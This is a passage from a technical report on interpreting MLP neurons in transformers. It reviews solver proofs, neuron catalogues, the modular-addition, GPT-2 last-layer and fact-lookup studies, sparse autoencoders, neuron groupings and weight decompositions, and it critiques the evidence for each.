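Somani instead used a solver, a program that either proves that a claim holds for every input in a stated set or returns an input where it fails. The smallest model had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It performed two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket, with 128 possible inputs each. For both tasks, Somani proved four things about the part of the model that does the work:

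- It makes the same choice as a simple written program on every input.
- Each of its connections is needed for at least one input.
- Irrelevant changes to the input don't affect the choice.
- Small changes to the final residual stream don't affect it either.

Somani then proved the same four properties for the quotation-mark task in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, on 1,280 prompts. The final check took about 67 seconds. But Somani first had to change the model by removing layer normalization, replacing the nonlinear functions and substituting a written program for an attention head's usual way of choosing tokens. The result therefore doesn't show how the original model does the task, and it concerns only the choice between two tokens.

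The verified part of the larger model includes its first MLP layer as a single block, with all its trained weights, so the proof doesn't explain any neurons. A solver can calculate exactly what such a block does on 1,280 prompts without anyone knowing what its neurons respond to.

Solvers can still find errors that testing on samples misses. In a related experiment, a proposed explanation agreed with every example in the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. Somani also found that, in the bracket task, a set of components worked on all 256 prompts used to choose it but failed on 9 of 256 new ones.

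### A procedure for a layer of 512 neurons

For a layer like the one in Bricken and colleagues' transformer, a researcher could combine these checks as follows. The sample sizes are illustrative.

1. Set aside separate text for writing and testing the explanations. Record all 512 neurons on at least 10 million tokens of each, enough to expect about ten examples of a feature that occurs once in a million tokens.
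2. Divide each neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals and read ten passages from each. List the features that the neuron responds to, its typical activation for each one and the tokens that it promotes.
3. Have a different person sort 110 new passages per neuron into the listed features or "none of these". Correct for the even sampling and report the remainder.
4. Check passages that contain each listed feature to see whether the neuron actually fires. This catches descriptions that are too broad.
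5. Calculate all 512 activations from the explanations on new text. Report loss recovered against both zero and average ablation, and repeat the test with shuffled explanations.
6. Ablate the unexplained activations, then the explained ones, then random sets of the same size. Report the average size of the change at each token as well as the average loss.
7. Run causal scrubbing, and look for missing features in the passages where the loss rises most.

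If each passage takes 20 seconds to judge, the reading in steps 2 and 3 takes about four months of full-time work for one person:

| Task | Passages | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the lists | 56,320 | 313 |
| Sort new passages | 56,320 | 313 |
| Have a second person repeat a tenth of the sorting | 5,632 | 31 |
| Total | 118,272 | 657 |

This covers 5,632 activation intervals, nearly 14 times as many as Bricken and colleagues scored by hand, but the results for individual neurons are still quite uncertain. If half of a neuron's 110 test passages fit no feature, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 percentage points, and that is before correcting for the even sampling. A feature responsible for 1% of the sampled activations would be missing from the first 110 passages about a third of the time.

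Step 5 is too much work for people to do by hand. Testing 10,000 tokens on all 512 neurons requires 5.12 million predictions, which would take more than 1,400 hours at one second each. A language model could make them for roughly $150 to $300 at the 2023 prices that Bricken and colleagues used in their cost estimate. Writing the explanations automatically costs far less than testing them. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on which language model writes the explanations. At that rate, one explanation for each of the 512 neurons would cost less than $3 in total.

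## What happened when researchers went through a layer neuron by neuron?

### A catalogue of early vision

The precedent for describing every neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. In 2020, researchers sorted all 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families. To understand a neuron, they generated images that strongly activated it, looked at photographs that did the same, and examined the weights connecting it to the layers before and after.

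In the first layer, most neurons detect edges or contrasts between colours. Detectors for lines and tiny curves appear by the third layer, for small circles and triangles by the fourth, and for boundaries between objects by the fifth. Researchers could use the weights to confirm a description. For example, one neuron in the fourth layer seemed to respond to the absence of colour, and almost all of its large weights were negative.

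The team estimated that it understood about 80% of the neurons in these early layers. In the whole model, it understood only about 3,000 of the 10,000. The 80% is a rough figure, since some neurons got an entire article and many others only a few minutes. The team suspected that some of its families of neurons were real and considered many others merely convenient. Many neurons in the fifth layer had no simple description because they seemed to be an intermediate step towards detecting animal body parts but still responded to much else.

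Neurons in early vision are also easier to explain than neurons in language models, because one description can cover a dozen neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. Text has no obvious counterpart to rotating a shape.

### A layer that does arithmetic

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, came much closer to explaining a whole MLP layer, in a model trained for a single task. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, divide the sum by 113 and give the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Its MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons, the same number as in the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

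The model places each number on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a sum above 112 simply goes past the starting point. The angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The trained model used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At each one, the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of the two separate numbers, and the attention and MLP layers combine them with identities such as

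cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrices then calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c and add up the results for the five frequencies. The right answer gets 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer can get close to 1 at one frequency, but not at all five. For example, an answer 35 too high gets 0.998 at frequency 42 but −0.52 at frequency 14. If all frequencies had equal weight, its total would be about 1.5, compared with 5 for the right answer.

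Nanda and colleagues found that for 433 of the 512 neurons (85%), a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. When they replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

The other 79 neurons kept their real activations in that test. To include them, the team reduced the whole layer's activations to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, which halved the loss. Removing those ten directions and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. So removing whatever the 79 neurons do outside the ten directions slightly improves the model. But the original loss was only about 0.00000024, so neither the 3% increase nor the halving matters in practice.

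These neurons would look polysemantic to someone who read only the examples that activate them most strongly. The cosine at frequency 42 is largest for the numbers 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78, which have nothing obvious in common. The team noticed that the activations repeated at regular intervals, then found the pattern by breaking the activations down into frequencies.

The simplicity of the task makes this analysis possible. A single rule determines every answer, and mathematicians already have a compact notation for it. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all without missing a rare feature. The layer also has 512 neurons to represent only about ten quantities, so unrelated features don't have to share neurons. Nanda and colleagues note that even this analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits to solve harder tasks.

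### Reading first-layer neurons from the weights

Researchers can work out part of what activates the neurons in an MLP layer from the weights, even though nobody has a formula for what such a layer computes in an ordinary language model. Gibson used the weights to find the first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to the general character of a text, such as neuron 704, which separates Commonwealth from American English.

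The attention heads that feed these neurons are the main obstacle. Leaving out small corrections, the weight that a head gives to the token t at position i is

pᵢ · c(t) / D

where pᵢ depends on the position and c(t) on the token. D is the sum of these products over all positions up to the current one, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1. Because D depends on every token in the text, so does the contribution of each token, and a fixed table of contributions seems impossible.

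However, some heads spread their attention over hundreds of tokens, in a pattern that depends only weakly on what those tokens are. For these heads, D averages over so many tokens that it changes little between texts. Gibson measured D for six such heads on one sample text and then treated it as a constant, which made it possible to tabulate each token's contribution to each neuron's input.

Gibson then ranked the neurons by the size of their 20th-largest token contribution and set a threshold to keep at least 100 of them. The tokens with the strongest effects on a selected neuron usually had an obvious theme. Gibson identified neuron 704 even though it never fired on the sample text.

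The approximation works less well when a text has an unusual number of words such as "the" and "of". For a neuron that responds to religious writing, it consistently underestimated the contributions in the Bible. For the typical selected neuron, it left about 14% of the variance in the real contributions unexplained.

This is a good account of one source of input to at most a few hundred neurons. It leaves out the rest of the layer's 3,072 neurons, which these six heads affect less. It also doesn't cover how the selected neurons affect the model's predictions.

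### Sorting the last layer of GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* assigns every neuron in the last MLP layer of the same model to a group. The grouping starts from an earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026). That paper found the single linear map that best predicts the layer's output from its input, then measured how far the real output was from this prediction at each token. A large difference means the nonlinear function matters a lot at that token.

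Balogh looked for neurons whose behaviour changed most between the quarter of tokens with the smallest differences and the 5% with the largest. Seven neurons, which Balogh calls "consensus" neurons, fired on 75–99% of the first group but 16–26% of the second. Neuron 2123, which Balogh calls an "exception handler", fired on 0.4% of the first group and 81% of the second.

Some of the evidence for this pattern is strong. Neuron 2123 fired on 95% of tokens when none of the seven consensus neurons fired, and on 0.5% when all seven did. In 1,000 trials with other neurons chosen for broadly similar firing rates, the gap never exceeded 54 percentage points. An untrained copy of the model had no such gap.

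Balogh also reports that neuron 2123 is 93–98% mutually exclusive with each consensus neuron. A figure of 96% means that both neurons fire on 4% of the tokens where at least one of them does. This result is less impressive because neuron 2123 is rarely active, so the figures would be high even if the neurons fired independently. For one of the seven pairs, two independent neurons with the same firing rates would score 89%.

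*Darkness Visible* then takes the 11% of tokens on which neuron 2123 fires strongly and groups other neurons by how often they fire there and how often they fire together. It names 27 neurons in all:

| Group | Neurons | How often they fire | Proposed role | Share of the layer's output size on exception tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including 2123 | 90–100% of exception tokens | Promote common words such as "the" and "in" | 54% |
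| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% of exception tokens | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments | 23% |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% of exception tokens | Detect the boundaries of paragraphs and clauses | 4% |
| Consensus | 7 | 79–91% of all tokens | Signal that the text is ordinary | Not reported |
| Remainder | About 3,040 | Varies | Adjust predictions to context by amplifying or suppressing signals from attention | Not reported |

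Ablating the Core, Differentiators and Specialists together (20 neurons) raises perplexity by 2.1%. Ablating the entire layer raises it by 16.9%, according to Balogh. In terms of loss, ablating the 20 neurons produces about 13% of the increase caused by ablating the whole layer. These 20 of the layer's 3,072 neurons are therefore far more important than average, but most of the layer's benefit must involve the consensus neurons and the unexplained remainder.

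The five Core neurons produce more than half of the output's size on exception tokens, yet ablating them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. The proposed explanation is that they always promote the same common words, which the residual stream already promotes. The 0.2% average also combines opposite effects, since ablating the Core raises perplexity by 2.4% where few consensus neurons fire and lowers it by 0.4% where many do. If completeness were measured by the size of the output covered, explaining these five neurons would count as explaining more than half of the layer on these tokens.

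### Is it a program?

*Darkness Visible* presents the 27 neurons as a readable program. If neuron 2123 fires, the program runs the Core, the Differentiators and the Specialists. Otherwise, the program is mostly a note that the layer's intervention does more harm than good.

Unlike the condition after "if" in a real program, neuron 2123 doesn't control what happens next. Setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on at ordinary tokens has no measurable effect. Both papers acknowledge this and call the neuron diagnostic rather than causal. They compare it to a display that counts votes, which one could remove without changing the election result. The "if" therefore describes a correlation between neurons.

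Even the correlation is weak for most of the named neurons. Only six of the 27 fire clearly more often when neuron 2123 does, and two of those by less than 10%. The others fire about as often whether or not the supposed exception path is active, though they may fire more strongly when it is. These others include the consensus neurons, which conflicts with the earlier finding that the consensus neurons usually don't fire when neuron 2123 does. Different definitions of firing may explain part of the conflict. The first paper counts only activations above 0.1, while the second also counts those below −0.1, which GELU neurons can produce.

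The labels also changed between papers. The first paper describes consensus neuron 2460 as responding to content words. The second gives its role as "relational embedding", with examples including "an", "into" and "per", which are not content words. A neuron that fires on 86% of tokens will fit many labels. Balogh notes that nobody had independently validated the first paper's labels.

The number of active consensus neurons does predict how much the layer matters. Ablating the layer raises perplexity by 43% at tokens where none of the seven fires and by 10% where all seven do. The 10% increase implies that skipping the layer when all seven fire would make the model worse. *Darkness Visible* nevertheless suggests skipping it at those tokens, because the layer lowers the average probability of the correct next token there by 0.02.

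The two results are compatible because loss depends on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the layer lowers the correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.86 in one place and raises it from 0.001 to 0.002 in another. The average probability falls, but the loss improves, because doubling a probability lowers the loss much more than the drop from 0.90 to 0.86 raises it.

### The other eleven layers

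*Darkness Visible* concludes that only the last layer has a readable structure of this kind. Its main evidence is how much the firing of two neurons overlaps, measured as the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The highest value among the Core neurons in the last layer is 0.998, while in the other eleven layers the highest value never exceeds 0.384.

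The comparison is unfair because the automatic search used in the other layers also failed to find the known structure in the last layer. Its highest value there was 0.123, lower than in any layer from the fifth to the eleventh. The search therefore can't show that the structure is absent from the other layers. Balogh had reported consensus neurons in six of the twelve layers, using a different method.

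High values are also less surprising for neurons that fire on almost every token. Two independent neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens would score about 0.90, and the lowest value within the Core is 0.91.

Balogh didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large either, but looked at the twelfth layer of each, which is the last layer only in GPT-2 Small. *Darkness Visible* predicts a similar structure in the larger models' final layers but doesn't test this. Balogh also suggests that a layer may use sharp on/off switching because it has too few neurons for anything smoother.

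*Darkness Visible* tested whether the remaining neurons store facts. Using 160 unfinished factual statements, it added up the neurons' outputs in order of size and checked whether the correct answer ranked among the top ten tokens. It did for only 18 statements. The correct answer "second" ranked at the top after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for the capital of France. The paper concludes that the last layer mainly adjusts predictions that earlier parts of the model have already made.

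### Looking for facts in individual neurons

In 2023, the *Fact Finding* team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how earlier MLP layers look up facts. They studied how Pythia-2.8B, a larger relative of Pythia-70M, identifies the sport an athlete plays, using about 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football.

The researchers first removed everything the model didn't need for this task, leaving five MLP layers, the third to the seventh, with about 50,000 neurons. These layers take the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and turn it into a representation of the sport. On a filtered set of athletes with two-token names, they produced the correct sport 86% of the time.

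A neuron can recognise "Michael Jordan" by computing the logical AND of the two names. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team first hypothesised that each neuron recognises several athletes and each athlete activates several neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire on "Tim Jordan", but the other neurons would recognise different sets of athletes, so the errors would cancel out. Three Pythia-70M neurons seem to identify "social security" this way.

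The hypothesis makes three predictions, and the team found evidence against all of them:

- The five layers should work independently of one another. But cutting the connections between them made the model considerably worse.
- A neuron that helps recall one fact about an athlete should help equally with every other fact. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years.
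- The neurons that deliver the answer should be the ones that combine the two names. But in the typical case, only about 23% of the combining happened in those neurons, and the rest had already happened earlier.

To measure combining, the team compared a neuron's average activation on four kinds of name:

(Michael Jordan) − (another first name + Jordan) − (Michael + another surname) + (neither)

The result is 0 if the neuron adds up separate contributions from the two names, 1 if it fires only when both are present, and −1 if either is enough. The team measured this before and after each neuron's nonlinear function to see where the names were combined. They warn that the calculation involved many subjective choices.

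### Scrambling names before looking them up

The second hypothesis was that the first few of these layers scramble each full name into its own direction, and later neurons look up the result. Without scrambling, a neuron that only adds up contributions from first names and surnames gets the same combined input from the pair Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as from the pair Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If both real names push it above its threshold, at least one of the invented names must too. Once each name has its own direction, a neuron can respond to only the real names.

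A linear probe could identify the sport for about 50% of athletes from the unprocessed names, compared with 33% for guessing, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Pure scrambling would have destroyed any sign of the sport until the lookup began. It also doesn't explain why the early layers produced larger outputs for the names of known athletes than for unknown combinations of names.

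A weaker version, in which the layers do some scrambling and some lookup, may still be right. The MLP outputs for recombined names were 60–70% of the way to being unrelated to those for the original names, compared with 20–40% when the team shuffled the layers' weights, so the layers scramble names more than expected by chance. The team found this version extremely hard to test because almost any result is compatible with it.

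They did find one neuron with a recognisable role. It fires more strongly on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average activation raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. In news articles, it fired mostly on baseball and sometimes on other sports such as cricket. In Wikipedia, it also fired on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". The team thinks the neuron is probably polysemantic but didn't investigate this in detail.

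### Why the attempt stopped

The project took the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person, and the team thinks it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the layers. They think this is because memorised facts have little structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help work out what George Brett plays, so a complete account of the lookup may be no shorter than the list of athletes. They suggest treating these layers as a black box and studying how the model represents and uses the facts after retrieving them.

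Later work also found no single place where models recall facts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as one asking which country the Colosseum is in. They found that the model produces the answer by adding together contributions from several independent mechanisms.

The data may also have been too narrow. With 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons, many accounts could fit the results equally well, and most of these neurons must also do things unrelated to athletes. The team does not rule out that another method would succeed.

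But the team had the same difficulty when the data was complete. They trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers, and again found no meaningful intermediate steps. The modular addition model also receives pairs of whole numbers, but its neurons were readable because one rule generates all 12,769 answers, whereas no rule generates the random labels.

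## Do other units explain what neurons leave over?

If a layer represents its features as overlapping directions, we can look for those directions instead of interpreting individual neurons. Researchers have also tried grouping neurons, splitting them, and breaking weight matrices into parts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions using only the layer's activations. Write a for the vector of all the neurons' activations at one token. The encoder calculates how strongly each learned feature j is present:

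fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · (a − b) + βⱼ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions:

a ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Each direction dⱼ has length 1 and one entry per neuron. Training adjusts the encoder vectors eⱼ, the directions dⱼ and the biases b and βⱼ to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the fⱼ. The penalty keeps most features at zero.

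Without the penalty, a good reconstruction would mean very little, because 4,096 random directions could almost certainly reproduce any activation vector in a 512-neuron layer exactly if any number of them could be added together.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer transformer. They considered more powerful ways of finding sparse features but worried that these might recover features the model itself can't access. They therefore used an encoder with one matrix and a ReLU, which is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

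The autoencoder recovered 79% of the loss with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072 features, or 256 for every neuron. Both figures use zero ablation as the baseline, so they would probably be lower against average ablation. They also measure the quality of the reconstruction, not how well anyone understands the features.

But the features were much easier to understand than the neurons. The median feature scored 12 on the rubric that gave the median neuron a 0. Claude's explanations of features correctly predicted which next tokens they promote in 74% of cases, compared with 58% for neurons.

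### One feature, at least 27 neurons

The Arabic-script feature is an example of what we miss when we read a layer neuron by neuron. Arabic script is rare in the training text but makes up 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and rises to 98% at high activations. The feature does not fire on all Arabic text. For example, it often does not fire on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fires instead.

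To check what the feature does, the team removed it from the activations and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. When they held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed to match the feature's label. The autoencoder's training did not use the model's predictions, so these effects are evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

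The same Arabic feature is nearly invisible in the list of neurons. Its direction has entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value for 27 of the 512 neurons, more than twice the roughly 0.044 that each neuron would have if the direction were spread evenly. Even neuron 489, the closest single match, responds to a mixture of foreign languages. Someone could describe all 27 neurons accurately and still not notice that together they distinguish Arabic from everything else.

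### From features back to neurons

Knowing the features doesn't explain any particular neuron. The decoder equation gives the activation of neuron i as

aᵢ ≈ bᵢ + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᵢ

where dⱼᵢ is the neuron's entry in the direction of feature j. If every feature involved 27 neurons as strongly as the Arabic one does, each neuron would have an entry of at least 0.1 in about 190 of the 3,636 features that Bricken and colleagues analysed, plus smaller entries in many others. That is similar to the roughly 150 sparse neurons that each ordinary neuron helped represent in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. "This neuron is 0.3 times Korean text plus 0.2 times web requests minus 0.1 times Arabic", continued for 190 terms, may be accurate, but it is hardly an explanation that a person could use.

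The equation also doesn't show what causes the neuron to fire. The encoder calculates each feature from the activations of all the neurons, including neuron i, so the sum describes activations that the neurons have already produced. To explain the cause, we would still have to connect the features to the neuron's input vector.

A transcoder avoids this circularity by using learned features to predict the layer's output from its input. The wider network that Paulo and Belrose trained to imitate a Pythia layer was a transcoder. But a transcoder replaces the neurons, so it can describe what the layer does without explaining how the neurons do it.

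Whether this matters depends on the goal. The feature alone is enough to tell whether the model represents Arabic. Predicting what happens after damaging neuron 489 requires the long sum, and explaining how the layer actually works requires the neurons as well.

### How far to trust the features

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its size, so they are not a fixed inventory of what the model represents. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in an autoencoder with 512 features, three in one with 4,096 and many more in one with 16,384. In a still larger one, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that smaller autoencoders learn features that summarize groups of similar ones. If so, the autoencoder's size sets the level of detail, and we can't determine how many features the layer has by counting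 those the autoencoder learns.

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different features too. *DUNE* reports an experiment on the image model DINOv2 that compared runs with different random starting values. The average similarity between matched directions was 13% for a standard sparse autoencoder, 81% for a version that allows a fixed number of active features, and 87% for one designed to be stable. The type of autoencoder can therefore make a large difference, though the numbers may differ for language models.

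The criticism with the widest consequences comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that nearly random directions can score almost as well as fully trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence for the features, but the result doesn't show that every trained feature is arbitrary. Almost any large enough set of directions may contain some that fit recognisable text, but perhaps only some trained directions affect the model consistently.

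Bricken and colleagues had run a related control by shuffling the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the shuffled transformer. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the team could find no sensible interpretation for the others. An autoencoder for a second transformer, trained normally from a different random start, had an Arabic feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first transformer's Arabic feature.

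The evidence is good for individual features like the Arabic one, which reappeared in another model and changed predictions as expected. There is much weaker evidence that all 4,096 features are real or that their descriptions explain 79% of the layer. The 79% figure did not come from a test that replaced the features' activations with predictions from written descriptions.

Even features with good descriptions may work poorly for changing the model. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) cites several studies in which sparse autoencoders often provided no better unit than the alternatives in causal tests. It proposes working with groups of neurons instead.

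### Groups of neurons that fire together

Their method starts with a table A, which has a row for every neuron and a column for every token in a sample of text. It approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a weight for every neuron. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature to add to reproduce the activations at one token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so features are never subtracted. The method also sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero, so each feature involves only a limited group of neurons. Y also shows which tokens each feature came from, so finding examples doesn't require a separate search.

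Shafran and colleagues tested 100 to 400 features per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o mini described each feature, and the team tested the description on five new sentences that fitted it and five that didn't. More than 75% of features matched the model's activations better on the sentences that fitted. This is a weak test, because a feature with a meaningless description would pass about half the time. The results were comparable to those of published sparse autoencoders and better than those of autoencoders trained on the same small dataset.

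The causal results were stronger. The team amplified features in the two larger models while the models continued the words "I think that", then had GPT-4o mini rate how clearly the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. The neuron groups did better than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions calculated from labelled examples of the concept.

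The groups also show that related features can share neurons, not only unrelated ones such as Korean text and web requests. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons. Amplifying that core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying these raised that day's score, and it lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. Studying a core neuron alone would show that it responds to days, but not how the model favors one day over the others.

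Detection and steering don't measure how much of the layer these features reproduce. Sums of 100 features can cover at most 100 dimensions of the layer's activations, while GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether the method works with thousands of features. For now, it finds useful groups of neurons for some concepts but leaves out much of the layer.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

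*DUNE* (May 2026) keeps the original units and divides each one into subunits. In language models, it splits coordinates of the MLP layer's output, not the neurons inside the layer. The three mixed Gemma units described earlier are output coordinates, so they are not evidence about neurons in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

An output coordinate is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. The method takes the tokens that activate the coordinate most strongly, calculates how much every neuron contributes on each one, and groups tokens with similar contributions. Each group becomes a subunit. If a neuron contributes much more to some groups than to the rest, its weight goes to those groups' subunits. Otherwise, its weight is split equally among all the subunits.

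As an invented example, suppose a coordinate reads three neurons with weights 2, 3 and 1. Web styling activates the first, conversation activates the second, and both activate the third. The method could create two subunits:

| | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Weight on neuron 3 | Value on a conversation token with activations (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinate | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
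| "Web styling" subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Conversation" subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The two values always add up to the original, so the model's predictions don't change. Since this would be true even of a meaningless split, *DUNE* includes a random split as a control. In the image model, inputs that activated a random subunit were no more alike than those that activated an original unit, while the subunits from the real method were far more coherent.

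In layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, the method made about 25 subunits per coordinate. To test them, a language model wrote descriptions and used them to predict activation strength. The subunits scored 8.3, the highest of any method tested, compared with 1.5 for the original coordinates. These scores appear to be correlations multiplied by 100, in which case a score of 8.3 means the predictions account for less than 1% of the variance in activation strength.

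On the other tests, the results depended on what counted as active. With the standard threshold of 1% of a unit's maximum, some sparse autoencoders and transcoders had better descriptions than the subunits. With a threshold of 25%, the subunits scored 85.5, higher than every alternative. But the higher threshold leaves out weak activations, where mixtures are often easiest to find. In another Gemma layer and in Qwen3 0.6B, the split was still exact, but the subunits' ranking against sparse autoencoders varied.

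Splitting a layer's output into subunits doesn't explain the neurons that feed it, which may be polysemantic themselves. Applying the same method to those neurons would mean grouping contributions from the residual stream, and the architecture gives us no reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful. We would also have to add the subunits together before applying ReLU, because applying it to each one separately generally gives a different result. Because the method splits each unit independently, several units can have subunits for the same concept.

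### Separating a neuron's weights by vocabulary

Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method that splits individual neurons without using any text. It takes one of a neuron's weight vectors and calculates the score that the unembedding matrix would give each token in the vocabulary. It then searches for nearby directions that strongly affect the scores of a few tokens and have little effect on the rest.

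Kurtosis, the same statistic that measured sparsity in Scherlis and colleagues' theory, measures how concentrated these scores are. In a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a direction that raises only ten sports words, all equally, has a kurtosis of about 1,000. One that raises those ten words and ten biblical words equally has a kurtosis of about 500. Increasing the kurtosis therefore favours separating the two groups. The method also penalises directions that move too far from the original weight vector, since otherwise it might find concentrated directions that have nothing to do with the neuron. After finding one component, it ignores the tokens that dominate that component and searches again, 50 times in all.

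To test each component's description, a language model wrote texts that fitted it and texts that didn't. The description passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the texts that fitted. Depending on the layer, 46–71% of descriptions passed in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, compared with 33–49% for matching features from sparse autoencoders and 17–25% for random descriptions.

Avrahamy and colleagues also subtracted single components from the weights. On texts assigned to the missing component, the neuron's activation fell towards zero, while its activations on other texts barely changed. On the output side, removing a component made its tokens appear 87–90% less often in text generated from the weight vector, while removing a different component made them appear slightly more often. These results are much better evidence that the components have separate functions than a language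 model's ability to describe them.

Descriptions built from the combined components work particularly well for moderate activations. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, they beat Choi and colleagues' descriptions in 63–69% of comparisons.

Still, in the earlier matching test, about half of even the strongest activations had no description that a judge could reliably recognise. The method also relies on the vocabulary to express what a neuron does, which suits a neuron that responds to biblical words better than one that responds to a token's position. And splitting neurons makes the account much longer. With 50 components for each neuron's input vector and 50 for its output vector, a layer of 512 neurons would need 51,200 descriptions.

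### Components of the weight matrices

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights too, but doesn't assume that either neurons or activation directions are the right units. It writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σₖ uₖvₖᵀ

Piece k takes the dot product of the layer's input with vₖ and multiplies uₖ by the result. If W is the matrix that feeds the neurons, one piece can affect many neurons, and the input weight vector of neuron i is the sum Σₖ uₖᵢvₖ.

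For example, suppose one piece detects Korean text and writes to neurons 1 and 2, while another detects citations and writes to neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 responds to both and looks polysemantic, but each piece detects only one thing. On a Korean text without citations, we should be able to remove the citation piece without changing the result.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the right ones can't be identified from the sum alone. The approach also aims to have few pieces active on any one input and to make each piece as simple as possible, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. One version, stochastic parameter decomposition, developed at Goodfire, estimates which pieces matter on an input by randomly ablating them. Later work extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2.

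This comes closer than a list of activation patterns to explaining how the layer computes, because the pieces are parts of the weights the model runs on. But a person still has to describe each piece, and the pieces in one layer affect those in the next through the same crowded residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect this to create misleading connections between pieces, like those they found between features.

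### Too many connections to read

Their own study shows what remains unexplained even with features for the whole MLP layer. They trained a one-layer transformer at Anthropic with 1,024 ReLU neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the neurons with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, then calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on everything it can influence.

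To find the weight from one token to another, for example, we take the dot product of the first token's embedding with the second token's unembedding vector. The original model never stores this number separately. Writing out all such weights makes the model more than 100 times larger:

| Connection | Explicit weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to next-token score | 21 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21 million |
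| Feature to next-token score | 17 million |
| Token or position to next-token score, through attention | 84 million |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 84 million |
| Attention between tokens or positions | 105 million |
| Total | About 331 million |

The model can't set these weights independently, because the roughly 17 million weights from one token to another all come from about 2 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Making one weight useful can therefore change others that should be zero. Turner and colleagues call a weight an interference weight if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour or makes its predictions worse.

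For example, when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN", the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this effect, so it does little harm. But someone reading the weights from largest to smallest would start with a connection that doesn't help the model.

The team therefore measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much removing the weight changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness put "T" first and the correct "E" second. Across the model, the great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

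Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms), from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But keeping 30% still leaves about 99 million weights. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly.

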